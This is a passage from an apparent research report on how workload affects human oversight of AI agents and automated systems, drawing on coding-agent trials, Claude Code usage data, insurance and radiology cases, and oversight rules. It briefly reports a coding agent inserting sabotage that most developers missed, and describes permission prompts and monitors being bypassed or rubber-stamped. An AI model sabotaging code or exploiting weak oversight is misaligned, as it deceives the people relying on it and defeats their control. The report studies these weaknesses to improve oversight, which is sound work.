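Fourteen of the 16 participants finished all six tickets with the tool, compared with eight without it. The increase in knowing what each agent was doing was borderline statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, and the increase in feeling in control could easily be due to chance.

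The study mainly measured speed and comfort. Long and colleagues confirmed that each completed ticket matched a real change in the code, but participants did not have to review that code. The researchers state that they did not directly measure how accurately people verified it. The study also compared working with the tool to working without it, and people could run several agents in both blocks, so the results don't show whether someone with three agents misses more than someone with one.

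There are reasons to suspect that they might. Nine of the 16 participants thought the tool made no difference to how easily they could check the output, and one said that with a plan in view they tended to keep going and were less likely to inspect the work deeply. The dashboard has the same weakness as counting a moving robot as active, because an agent that is busy doing the wrong thing looks like one doing the right thing. Similarly, in the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's steps and assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

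Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### Recruiters with a better adviser

In the best-known earlier experiment in this area, described in the 2022 working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. The recruiters had to decide whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. An international survey had already tested the applicants' ability, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others each got recommendations from one of three AIs, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The instructions told them how accurate their AI was.

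Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed its advice more often. They also clicked on less of the available information, though this difference was less certain. They had no side work, so their effort fell because the AI was better, as the incentive models predict.

Dell'Acqua also concluded that recruiters made better decisions with the worse AI. This conclusion is based on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. When decisions were scored only as right or wrong, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from the paper's results that recruiters were right about 72% of the time without AI, 75% with the worse AI and 74% with the better one.

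This experiment complicates the case for more attentive overseers, because recruiters with the better AI would have been more accurate if they had accepted all its recommendations. The AI alone would have been right in 85 of every 100 cases, but recruiters using it were right in 74. They must therefore have overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones in every 100 cases. Collins doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same difference in accuracy, partly because the two groups also read differently worded praise of their AI, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

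*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments in which an AI interviewed job candidates. Candidates shortlisted with the help of the AI interview passed a later human interview more often than those shortlisted from CVs alone, by 17.5 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in the other, though both estimates are imprecise. This suggests that AI can better inform recruiters' judgement, but the experiments did not vary how much other work the recruiters had.

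### When reviewers are short of time

Side work leaves less time for review, so experiments that vary the time available are more relevant. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this once without AI and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

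In about 7% of cases, a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger, and the experts gave more weight to the AI's estimate. Counting only how often reviewers went wrong would have missed this effect. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did when they worked alone. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found people relying more on automation under time pressure, while others found them relying on it less.

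Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, gave 40 experienced freelance developers either one hour or four hours to build a small web application with any AI tools they liked. The researchers estimated how many steps each person would have needed without AI (m) and counted how many they took with it (n). The offloading score is the share of steps that the AI saved:

(m − n) / m

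Someone who took 11 steps to do a job that would otherwise have needed 20 scores 0.45. Developers with one hour averaged 0.451, compared with 0.308 for those with four. The one-hour group also reused the AI's output more directly and had fewer exchanges with it. Yet the two groups rated their mental load almost the same, so people may not feel the change.

The score measures how much developers relied on the AI, not how many errors they missed, and relying on the AI when it is right saves time without doing harm. But developers with higher scores generally understood their finished code less well, which would make a later fault harder to find. The exceptions were those who used the AI to learn about parts of the task that were new to them.

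A deadline is still only a partial substitute for side work, because it doesn't make a developer switch between jobs and remember where each one stood. Reviewing with an AI's help may itself involve some of that switching. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that an AI assistant increased people's workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the code's size or their experience. The paper's explanation is that they had to understand the code and manage the assistant at the same time. If so, even a reviewer with no other duties has something of a second task when using an assistant.

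### The experiment still needed

None of these experiments gave the same items to overseers who had other work and overseers who only reviewed, though this comparison would not be hard to set up. Dhanorkar and colleagues observe more generally that research on human oversight is mostly either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures.

One group of developers would build a feature while an agent asked them for permission to run commands, as in Anthropic's trial. The software would record each request and its timing, then replay the sequence to a second group whose only task was to judge the requests. One request in each session, at a random point, would be dangerous. Both groups need to judge the same requests because in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the share of people who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Differences that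 large could easily hide an effect of side work or make one appear where there is none.

The second group would know less about the project, which might cancel out the advantage of having more time. A third group should therefore plan the feature and instruct the agent, as the first group did, but then only answer its requests. If the third group caught more than the first, the difference would be due to side work. If it caught more than the second, the likely reason would be that it knew the project better. A fourth group could do the same as the third while also answering unrelated emails, to separate the effect of being busy from the effect of wanting the agent to finish.

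Experiments should vary the amount of material to review independently of these other factors. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind in which the reviewers were AI models. They wrongly gave the all-clear in 27 of 56 runs with sixteen pieces of work and four teammates, and in none of 16 runs with four pieces of work and sixteen teammates. The failures therefore increased with the amount of work, not the size of the team. People may behave differently, but the same design would work for testing them.

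Planted errors should resemble mistakes that agents make, because tests with planted defects can overstate how many errors reviewers detect, as *Counting the Bandages* (2026) warns. That study was meant to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI made no natural errors in 140 documents. Researchers should also count how often people refuse harmless requests, since people whose only job is to judge requests may refuse more of them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used planted errors in AI-written plans to look for both missed errors and needless doubt.

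Participants should have something to lose. The researchers could tell them that approved commands will run, and let a dangerous command delete the last hour's work from a copy of the project. The researchers could also pay participants for finished features, as an employer in effect does.

Anthropic's trial was large enough for the basic comparison. If half of its 1,053 testers had only reviewed, the trial would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 13.6% and 20%. Detecting a difference between 13.6% and 30% would take only about 100 people in each group. If the researchers also recorded how much of the feature each group finished, an employer would need only the failure rate and the cost of a failure to apply the break-even formula.

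## Workplace data on people who supervise AI while doing their own jobs

Companies already hold records of how people supervise AI during ordinary work. Unlike most participants in experiments, these people have real projects, real deadlines and something to lose. But nobody planted the errors in their work, so it is usually impossible to tell how many they missed.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

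Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission to run single commands. It can also write a plan for a whole task and wait for the user to accept it before starting. According to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. That may well be true, since testers in its trial stopped only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence for it. Suppose that 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous and that users refuse 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because the agent is taking the wrong approach. A user who catches every dangerous command then approves 96.9% of prompts, compared with 97% for a user who catches none.

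The 97% also covers only the commands that users are asked to approve. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules allowed almost anything in practice, for example by letting the agent run any Python program. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, and commands that run this way are not counted in the 97%.

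Developers have a reason to do this when the prompts keep interrupting their own work. Anthropic reports that prompt fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a payroll software company, towards bypassing the checks entirely.

Developers sometimes disagree with the agent's plans. They may be more willing to reject a plan than a command because the plan determines what they will get, so rejecting a bad one helps their project, while refusing a command mostly delays it. A plan also tends to arrive while the developer is still thinking about the task, whereas a prompt to approve a command may arrive an hour later, when they are doing something else.

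However, users might reject plans more often than commands even if they read both equally carefully, because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan has 16 separate choices and the user has a 3% chance of objecting to each, the user will object to at least one in 39% of plans. Users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds about what they want, rather than because they caught an error.

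Experience seems to change how people supervise the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises another Anthropic study, based on millions of interactions, which found that experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often during complex tasks. They had partly replaced review with monitoring. The interruptions suggest that someone who approves commands automatically may still be paying attention. However, these users may also have interrupted more because they gave the agent harder tasks, and a count of interruptions leaves out failures that nobody noticed.

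### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic came closer to measuring missed errors by examining sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live company database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

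Of the flagged sessions in which users approved commands by hand, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automated check judged the commands. The rate was also lower with the automated check at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, though, and Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and Anthropic flagged 1,000 of the manual ones, of which 63 contained serious harm. If it also flagged 1,000 automated sessions, 24 of those contained serious harm, and the check looks much safer. If it flagged 3,000 automated sessions, 72 contained serious harm, and the check looks slightly worse. The conclusion reverses once flagging is about 2.6 times as common in automated sessions. A difference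 that large would be surprising, but some difference is plausible, because a blocked command might look alarming enough to get a session flagged even though it did no damage.

The automated check was optional at the time, so users also chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval when working on a live database because a mistake there can easily cause serious harm. Others may have chosen the automated check for long jobs they did not intend to watch. Those jobs have more opportunities to go wrong, so the comparison would then understate the check's benefit. All the sessions came from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data, and these owners may differ from other users.

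It is also unclear how many of the harmful actions in manual sessions a person saw. Users' own rules let many commands run without a prompt, so some of the 6.3% may be due to a rule someone wrote weeks earlier rather than a careless click. The comparison is relevant to choosing between a busy developer and an automated check. Like Anthropic's trial, it provides little evidence about side work, because it included no dedicated reviewers.

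### When developers watch and when they check

A usage log records that a developer clicked "approve", but not what the developer read first or was thinking. Interviews can provide some of that information. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed their 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025, and let them explain in their own words what overseeing an agent meant. Twelve of them used agents every day.

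These developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and when they did, they mostly skimmed its log. Some became suspicious if a task ran unusually long or a conversation went on for many turns, because they had learned that agents tend to lose track of the task at that point. Two said that correcting an agent partway through did not work well, and one of them would instead stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

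The developers put more effort into preparing the work and checking the result. Some wrote lists of things the agent must never delete. Many divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately, or argued with the agent about its plan before letting it write any code. How carefully they checked the result depended on what it was for. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would need to know how the code worked to make decisions. Another, building prototypes for demonstrations, was happy to let the agent "just run wild".

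When there was too much to read, the developers used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They ran tests and treated a pass as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

Treating passing tests as proof that code is correct is risky because tests can miss defects, as they did with the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. If the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests. One developer in the interviews accepted this point and argued that people should take full responsibility for the tests and could then stop reading the code.

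Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects check its work least where they are least able to spot an error. One participant had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before. They had read every line and said the code "looked legit".

Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is a reasonable check if the agents make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But if they share half their errors, both are wrong about 5% of the time, and their wrong answers may match.

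Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. One participant said that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", which is fairly direct evidence that pressure to produce reduces oversight. Still, the interviews cannot show how much reliability the developers lost, because people can describe only the errors they eventually found. Participants may also have overstated how careful they are, particularly since most worked at the same company as the interviewer.

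### Managing agents at Anthropic

Many Anthropic employees now run too many agents to read most of the output, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August 2026, the agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour that an employee worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to Park's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. These figures add up the hours of agents running at the same time and assume that each employee works 40 hours a week.

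Employees have responded by doing more of what the report calls meta-work. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) puts the share at 29% for the infrastructure teams, the highest of any group.

Park explains that the 22% comes from an automatic classifier, which read one-line summaries of 2,000 chats and decided whether each was about meta-work or the work itself. It doesn't measure the share of working time that employees spend checking agents. Meta-work included planning and reviewing for other agents, but also building dashboards, writing reusable instructions and documenting how a team works. Some of this is oversight and some is ordinary management. An employee who spends a day building an agent to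 sort other agents' requests is doing a lot of meta-work but may not have checked anything.

In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for human input. A manager can see this waiting and may want to reduce it, but cannot tell from the logs how well the employee reviewed the work before replying. One employee quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, which leaves less time for answering agents.

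The agents make it hard to decide which of them to answer first. Hochstein quotes an engineer who compared them to children who want a juice box opened but sound as urgent as a child with a bleeding finger. In the queueing example, an overseer could answer alarms within a minute on average by dropping other work whenever one sounded, but only if the overseer could tell alarms from less urgent requests.

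The report also estimates how long one person would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

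Nobody needs to read all of this, since much of it is presumably working notes and drafts that the agent later replaces. But an engineer who read for ten hours a week would cover only about 2% of it, and a dedicated overseer who read for 40 hours would cover less than 10% of one engineer's output. For these engineers, choosing what to read therefore matters more than having no other work.

In one encouraging result about quality, the report found that colleagues deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by hand. Park explains that the researchers compared the agents' code with code that the same person wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. This is a better comparison than most because it holds the person and the project constant.

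People delete or revert faulty code only when someone finds the fault. If people read agents' code less carefully, they may miss more faults, and the code will look as good as before. Employees may also keep the hardest parts for themselves, which would make their own code look worse than it is. Outsiders cannot check either possibility because Anthropic, which sells the agent, has published only totals and charts.

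### More code for the same reviewers

In most software companies, a colleague reviews new code before it joins the shared codebase. Reviewers usually have their own code to write, so the two tasks compete for their time. AI increases the amount of code to review. Kwa (2026) notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. If total review time had stayed the same, each line would have received an eighth as much of it, though automated reviewers may have taken over some of the work.

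Smaller increases can also overwhelm reviewers. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research by Sarkar in which organisations that used the coding agent Cursor merged 26% more changes than those that did not. Suppose a reviewer is busy 80% of the time and each review takes half an hour on average. By the queueing formula, a change waits two hours for its review. With 15% more changes, the wait rises to almost six hours. With 26% more, the reviewer has more than a full day's work every day and never catches up. The reviewer then has to read faster, give up other work or hand some reviews to someone else.

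A 2025 study of open-source software by Feiyang Xu and colleagues suggests that experienced developers write less code as they review more. It examined projects before and after the arrival of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Most of the extra code came from less experienced contributors, and it needed more rework to meet the projects' standards. The core developers, who maintain the projects, reviewed 6.5% more code and wrote 19% less original code.

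These developers let their own work suffer to keep reviewing, whereas overseers who have other work and an output target do the reverse. Many of the developers probably care about the project as a whole, and no manager counts their output. An employee with a bonus for finished features would have more reason to cut the reviews short. The study measured how much the core developers reviewed, not how well, so it doesn't show whether they missed more defects.

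### The strain of supervising AI

In March 2026, researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, published a survey of 1,488 full-time US workers about what they call "AI brain fry". The survey asked about mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" that went "beyond one's cognitive capacity". According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of AI users said they had experienced it. Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches and slower decisions.

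This wording makes the 14% hard to interpret. Someone who spent an afternoon rewriting a report with a chatbot could answer yes without having overseen anything. The question also covers any time in the past, so one bad day counts as much as constant exhaustion. And it asks people to identify the cause of their fatigue, although they may not know whether it comes from the AI or from the amount of work they do with it.

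The survey's comparisons between workers are more useful. Futurism's *Workers Are Cooked* describes oversight as the most draining way of using AI and reports that a high degree of it predicted 12% more mental fatigue. Axios reports that workers using several tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk. This fits the interviews in which developers found it tiring to run three agents at once. But these workers may already have had more demanding jobs, and the researchers told Axios they had seen the problem in people regarded as high performers.

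ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 19% in human resources, 18% in software engineering and about 9% in management. Differences of a few points may be due to chance. If 100 marketing staff answered, for instance, the margin of error on their 26% would be about 9 points either way.

Using more AI tools did not always go with higher productivity, either, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios reports that using AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks could reduce the fatigue. An employer could therefore make an overseer's job less tiring by automating some of the side work, provided it did not add another agent to watch.

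Reviewers' fatigue does not show what share of errors they catch. Tired reviewers probably miss more, and the researchers list more errors among the effects of brain fry, but a reviewer who approves everything unread may not feel tired. In Padmakumar and colleagues' experiment, developers with a tight deadline relied more on AI but did not report much more mental load. An employer whose staff reported little strain in a survey would not know whether the oversight was easy or whether nobody was doing it.

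### Doctors who reviewed insurance claims in seconds

Software companies have had AI agents for only a few years, but health insurers have long asked doctors to approve decisions that a computer system has prepared. These doctors have no unrelated second task, but they have many claims to review, so time spent on one claim leaves less for the others.

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on a system at Cigna, a large American insurer. The system checked whether the tests and treatments on each claim were ones the company accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If they were not, it passed the claim to a doctor for denial, and doctors could sign off on denials in batches. Company records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to open a patient's file.

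Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting software, not AI, that it helped pay routine claims faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. These are fair points about the harm a wrong denial could do, although a patient might still have to pay the bill. But they don't show what the doctor's review added. The oversight is nominal either way, because the doctor has nothing to decide if matching the codes settles the claim, and 1.2 seconds is too short to judge the claim if it doesn't.

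The number of wrong denials is unknown. Appeals would reveal some of them, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, according to a company document cited by ProPublica. With so few appeals, Cigna could deny many valid claims and see little sign of it in its own records.

Doctors who have minutes for each case can also be under pressure. In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a former Cigna doctor who reviewed cases one by one. She said that managers tracked her speed and pressed her to work faster, and that the nurses' notes she was supposed to rely on sometimes contained errors. Cigna replied that it expected its doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. One former employee's account cannot establish how common this was, but what she described matches the conflict in the multitask incentive model, where the employer measures speed and cannot easily measure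 care.

### Radiologists who read with AI

Radiologists also work through long lists of cases, and AI has made some of them faster without any measured loss of quality. In 2025, Jonathan Huang and colleagues reported on an American hospital group where AI drafted X-ray reports and radiologists checked and corrected them. The radiologists averaged 160 seconds per report with the AI and 189 seconds without it. Other radiologists assessed 800 of the reports and found no significant difference in accuracy or writing quality.

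A sample of 800 reports is large enough to detect a general decline but not an increase in rare, serious mistakes. If half of the reports had used AI and 1% of reports normally contained such a mistake, about four of the 400 AI reports would normally contain one. Even if AI doubled that to eight, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Breast cancer screening provides stronger evidence, because missed cancers often come to light later whether or not anyone rechecks the scan. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which AI scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. With AI, one radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

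The new arrangement reduced the number of readings by 44%. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and false alarms were about equally common. In results published in 2026, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference was small enough to be due to chance, but the results rule out a large increase in missed cancers.

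This is a rare case in which a workplace measured the catch rate properly and found no detectable harm from less human review. It helped that the AI was good at ranking scans by risk, so the second radiologist spent time on the scans that needed it most. It also helped that the radiologists still had to judge each image themselves and could not sign off on them in batches, as Cigna's doctors could.

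Radiologists can still be misled when the AI is wrong. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The Swedish results may therefore depend on an AI that rarely makes serious mistakes, and a screening programme with a less accurate AI could do worse.

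The trial also reduced the radiologists' workload. At 50 readings an hour, each 10,000 readings saved would free 200 hours of a radiologist's time. A hospital could let radiologists use that time to look longer at difficult scans, or it could give them more scans to read. The trial did not test whether radiologists would still find as many cancers if the hospital filled the time with more scans.

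## Rules and design changes meant to preserve control

Most employers can decide how much other work an overseer does, but regulators have limited that choice at swimming pools and in airliners. The law on AI requires human oversight in many settings but does much less to regulate what else the overseer may do at the time. Employers can also redesign the job, and researchers have tested some ways to do this.

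### Lifeguards: no other tasks while on watch

Under the *2024 MAHC Code*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's model code for public pools, lifeguards watching swimmers "shall not be assigned other tasks that intrude on" that work. They may not hold social conversations, or keep a phone, a music player or anything to read at their station. Even a pool small enough for one person to watch must have two lifeguards present, and a remote monitoring system cannot replace them.

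The code is only guidance until a government adopts it, as the State of Oregon did with three chapters of the 2023 edition. Other states have their own wording. A rule published by the Wisconsin Legislature (2023) forbids duties that "may distract the lifeguard's attention". In Ohio, according to the City of Shelby's *Public Swimming Pools*, lifeguards on duty may not teach or coach swimming. This ban covers even a task that keeps the lifeguard facing the water. A teacher watches the pupils and may miss someone else who is drowning.

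These rules exist mainly because lifeguards have little time to notice and reach a swimmer in trouble. The American Red Cross's *Red Cross Lifeguard Surveillance Guidelines* call for a scan of the whole zone within 30 seconds, and the CDC code requires lifeguards to be able to reach the edge of their zone within 20 seconds. With continuous 30-second scans, a swimmer who slips under waits 15 seconds on average before the lifeguard next looks at that spot. If the lifeguard spends a minute between scans directing people to the locker rooms, a task that CIRSA's *Importance of Lifeguards Reference* (2019) advises against, the average wait rises to 45 seconds.

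The reasoning behind these rules is stronger than the evidence that they work. In 2001, the consultancy Jeff Ellis and Associates sank manikins without warning at about 90 American pools. Lifeguards took an average of 1 minute 14 seconds to notice, and noticed fewer than half of the manikins within 30 seconds. The tests did not compare lifeguards who had other tasks with lifeguards who had none, so they show only that people assigned to watch can still be slow to notice.

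The rules allow side work at other times. At a pool run by SwimOC (2025), two lifeguards swap roles every 30 minutes when fewer than 15 people are in the water. One only watches the swimmers while the other does jobs around the pool, which SwimOC specifies "IS NOT a break". The employer gets half an hour of other work from each lifeguard every hour, and the swimmers always have someone dedicated to watching them.

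This arrangement needs a second person, and WorkSafe Queensland's *Supervision at public swimming pools* acknowledges that some pools in small Australian towns have only one staff member on duty. It also helps that anyone at the pool can see a lifeguard looking at a phone, whereas someone walking past an office can't tell whether the person at the screen is checking an agent's work or writing a report.

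### One pilot at the controls

European rules require two pilots in any commercial jet and in any other airliner with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone for two hours or more at a time. The lone pilot would do the flying, radio work and checking that two people now share, but would have no unrelated second task.

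The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as the present arrangement. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They gave three main reasons:

- A second pilot catches slips. In one simulator session, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the other pilot came back.
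- A second pilot notices when the first is ill. In an older study, colleagues took 90 seconds on average to detect a subtle, simulated incapacitation. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could do this as reliably.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes.

The lone pilots were also bored, and 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while one pilot flew alone. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

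The evidence is mixed. In one study, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. However, few crews took part, and the rested pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The study also could not establish how well the systems meant to replace the second pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not supplied details of those systems.

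So nobody has shown that one pilot is safe enough. That is weaker than finding that one pilot is dangerous, but it was enough for the regulator, EASA, to hold off. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that more research and new technology would be needed first. EASA had already moved its decision from 2027 to 2030, according to *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025). Anyone who wants to remove a pilot has to prove that the flight stays as safe, whereas Uber could take the second person out of its test cars without any such proof.

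### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers and their employers

The EU's AI Act imposes its main oversight duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 is addressed to providers, the companies that develop the systems. They must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

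- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

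Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk.

Neither article limits an overseer's workload, whether by capping cases per hour or systems per person or by barring other tasks during the same hours. Article 26 even preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A court could decide that "necessary support" includes enough time, or that nobody can effectively oversee a system while answering twelve emails an hour, but a deployer cannot know in advance whether it will.

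The instructions may be a more practical route, because providers have to describe the oversight measures in them and deployers have to follow them. A company that sells hiring software could specify that a reviewer should assess no more than ten shortlists a day, and its customers would have a legal reason to comply. But the company would have little commercial reason to set that limit, since a rival's software without one would look cheaper to run.

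The high-risk duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, the duties will usually not cover a developer who approves an ordinary coding agent's commands, because writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

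### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. An organisation can avoid the article by having a person take part in the decision, so European regulators had to specify how much that person must do. Their 2017 guidelines require oversight that is "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

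The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output.

This comes closer to a workload limit than anything in the AI Act. A European insurer whose doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, as Cigna's did, would have trouble showing that the doctors had considered all the relevant data. But it sets no minimum time per case either, and a high agreement rate is weak evidence of carelessness, as it was for the users who approved 97% of a coding agent's prompts.

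Having a human reviewer also benefits a company legally, whether or not the reviewer catches errors. Tech Policy Press' *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that companies can escape the GDPR's protections merely by setting up human review departments. A token reviewer does not satisfy the guidelines, but someone has to investigate to discover that the review is token. Until then, an overseer with a full load of other work keeps the company outside Article 22 as well as an attentive one would, and costs less.

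### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies and found that they relied on people to do things that the evidence suggests people cannot do. The policies then legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a dubious risk score, point to the official who has the final say, and blame that official when the score turns out to be wrong. Green proposes that agencies should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should be able to review the agency's case and reject it before the algorithm is adopted.

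Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability and that a badly designed oversight role creates an illusion of control. They propose spreading the work over several layers. For example, a radiologist corrects individual reports, someone else reviews months of results for signs that the system is getting worse, and a compliance officer can demand changes to the system. The reviewer does not have to catch each error as it happens, so side work should interfere less with that job.

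Another reply to Green is that imperfect oversight still stops some errors, but his criticism is about systems that an agency would never have adopted without the reassurance of a human reviewer. Whether the reviewer is a net benefit depends on what the agency would have done without one, which is hard to establish for any particular agency.

Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, make a sharper version of the objection for general-purpose AI in policing. They argue that to find an error in an AI's analysis of a case, an officer must already know the right analysis or work it out, and then the AI has saved no time. Police therefore can't have both real oversight and the promised gain in productivity. This seems right about omissions, since an officer can discover that a summary left out a crucial witness only by reading the file. But it is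 too strong as a general claim, because checking a date against the file takes seconds and a programmer can test code without rewriting it. It does describe the usual situation of overseers with other duties, where the time the AI saves has already been assigned to other work.

### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the image of a real bag and alert the screener immediately if they miss it. This practice, called threat image projection, addresses a well-documented tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. In a laboratory search task by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The same group later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved people's detection of the rare targets that followed. Much of the gain came from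 people becoming more willing to report a target, so they also raised more false alarms.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose the same method for AI agents. They call the planted errors canaries, and suggest that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

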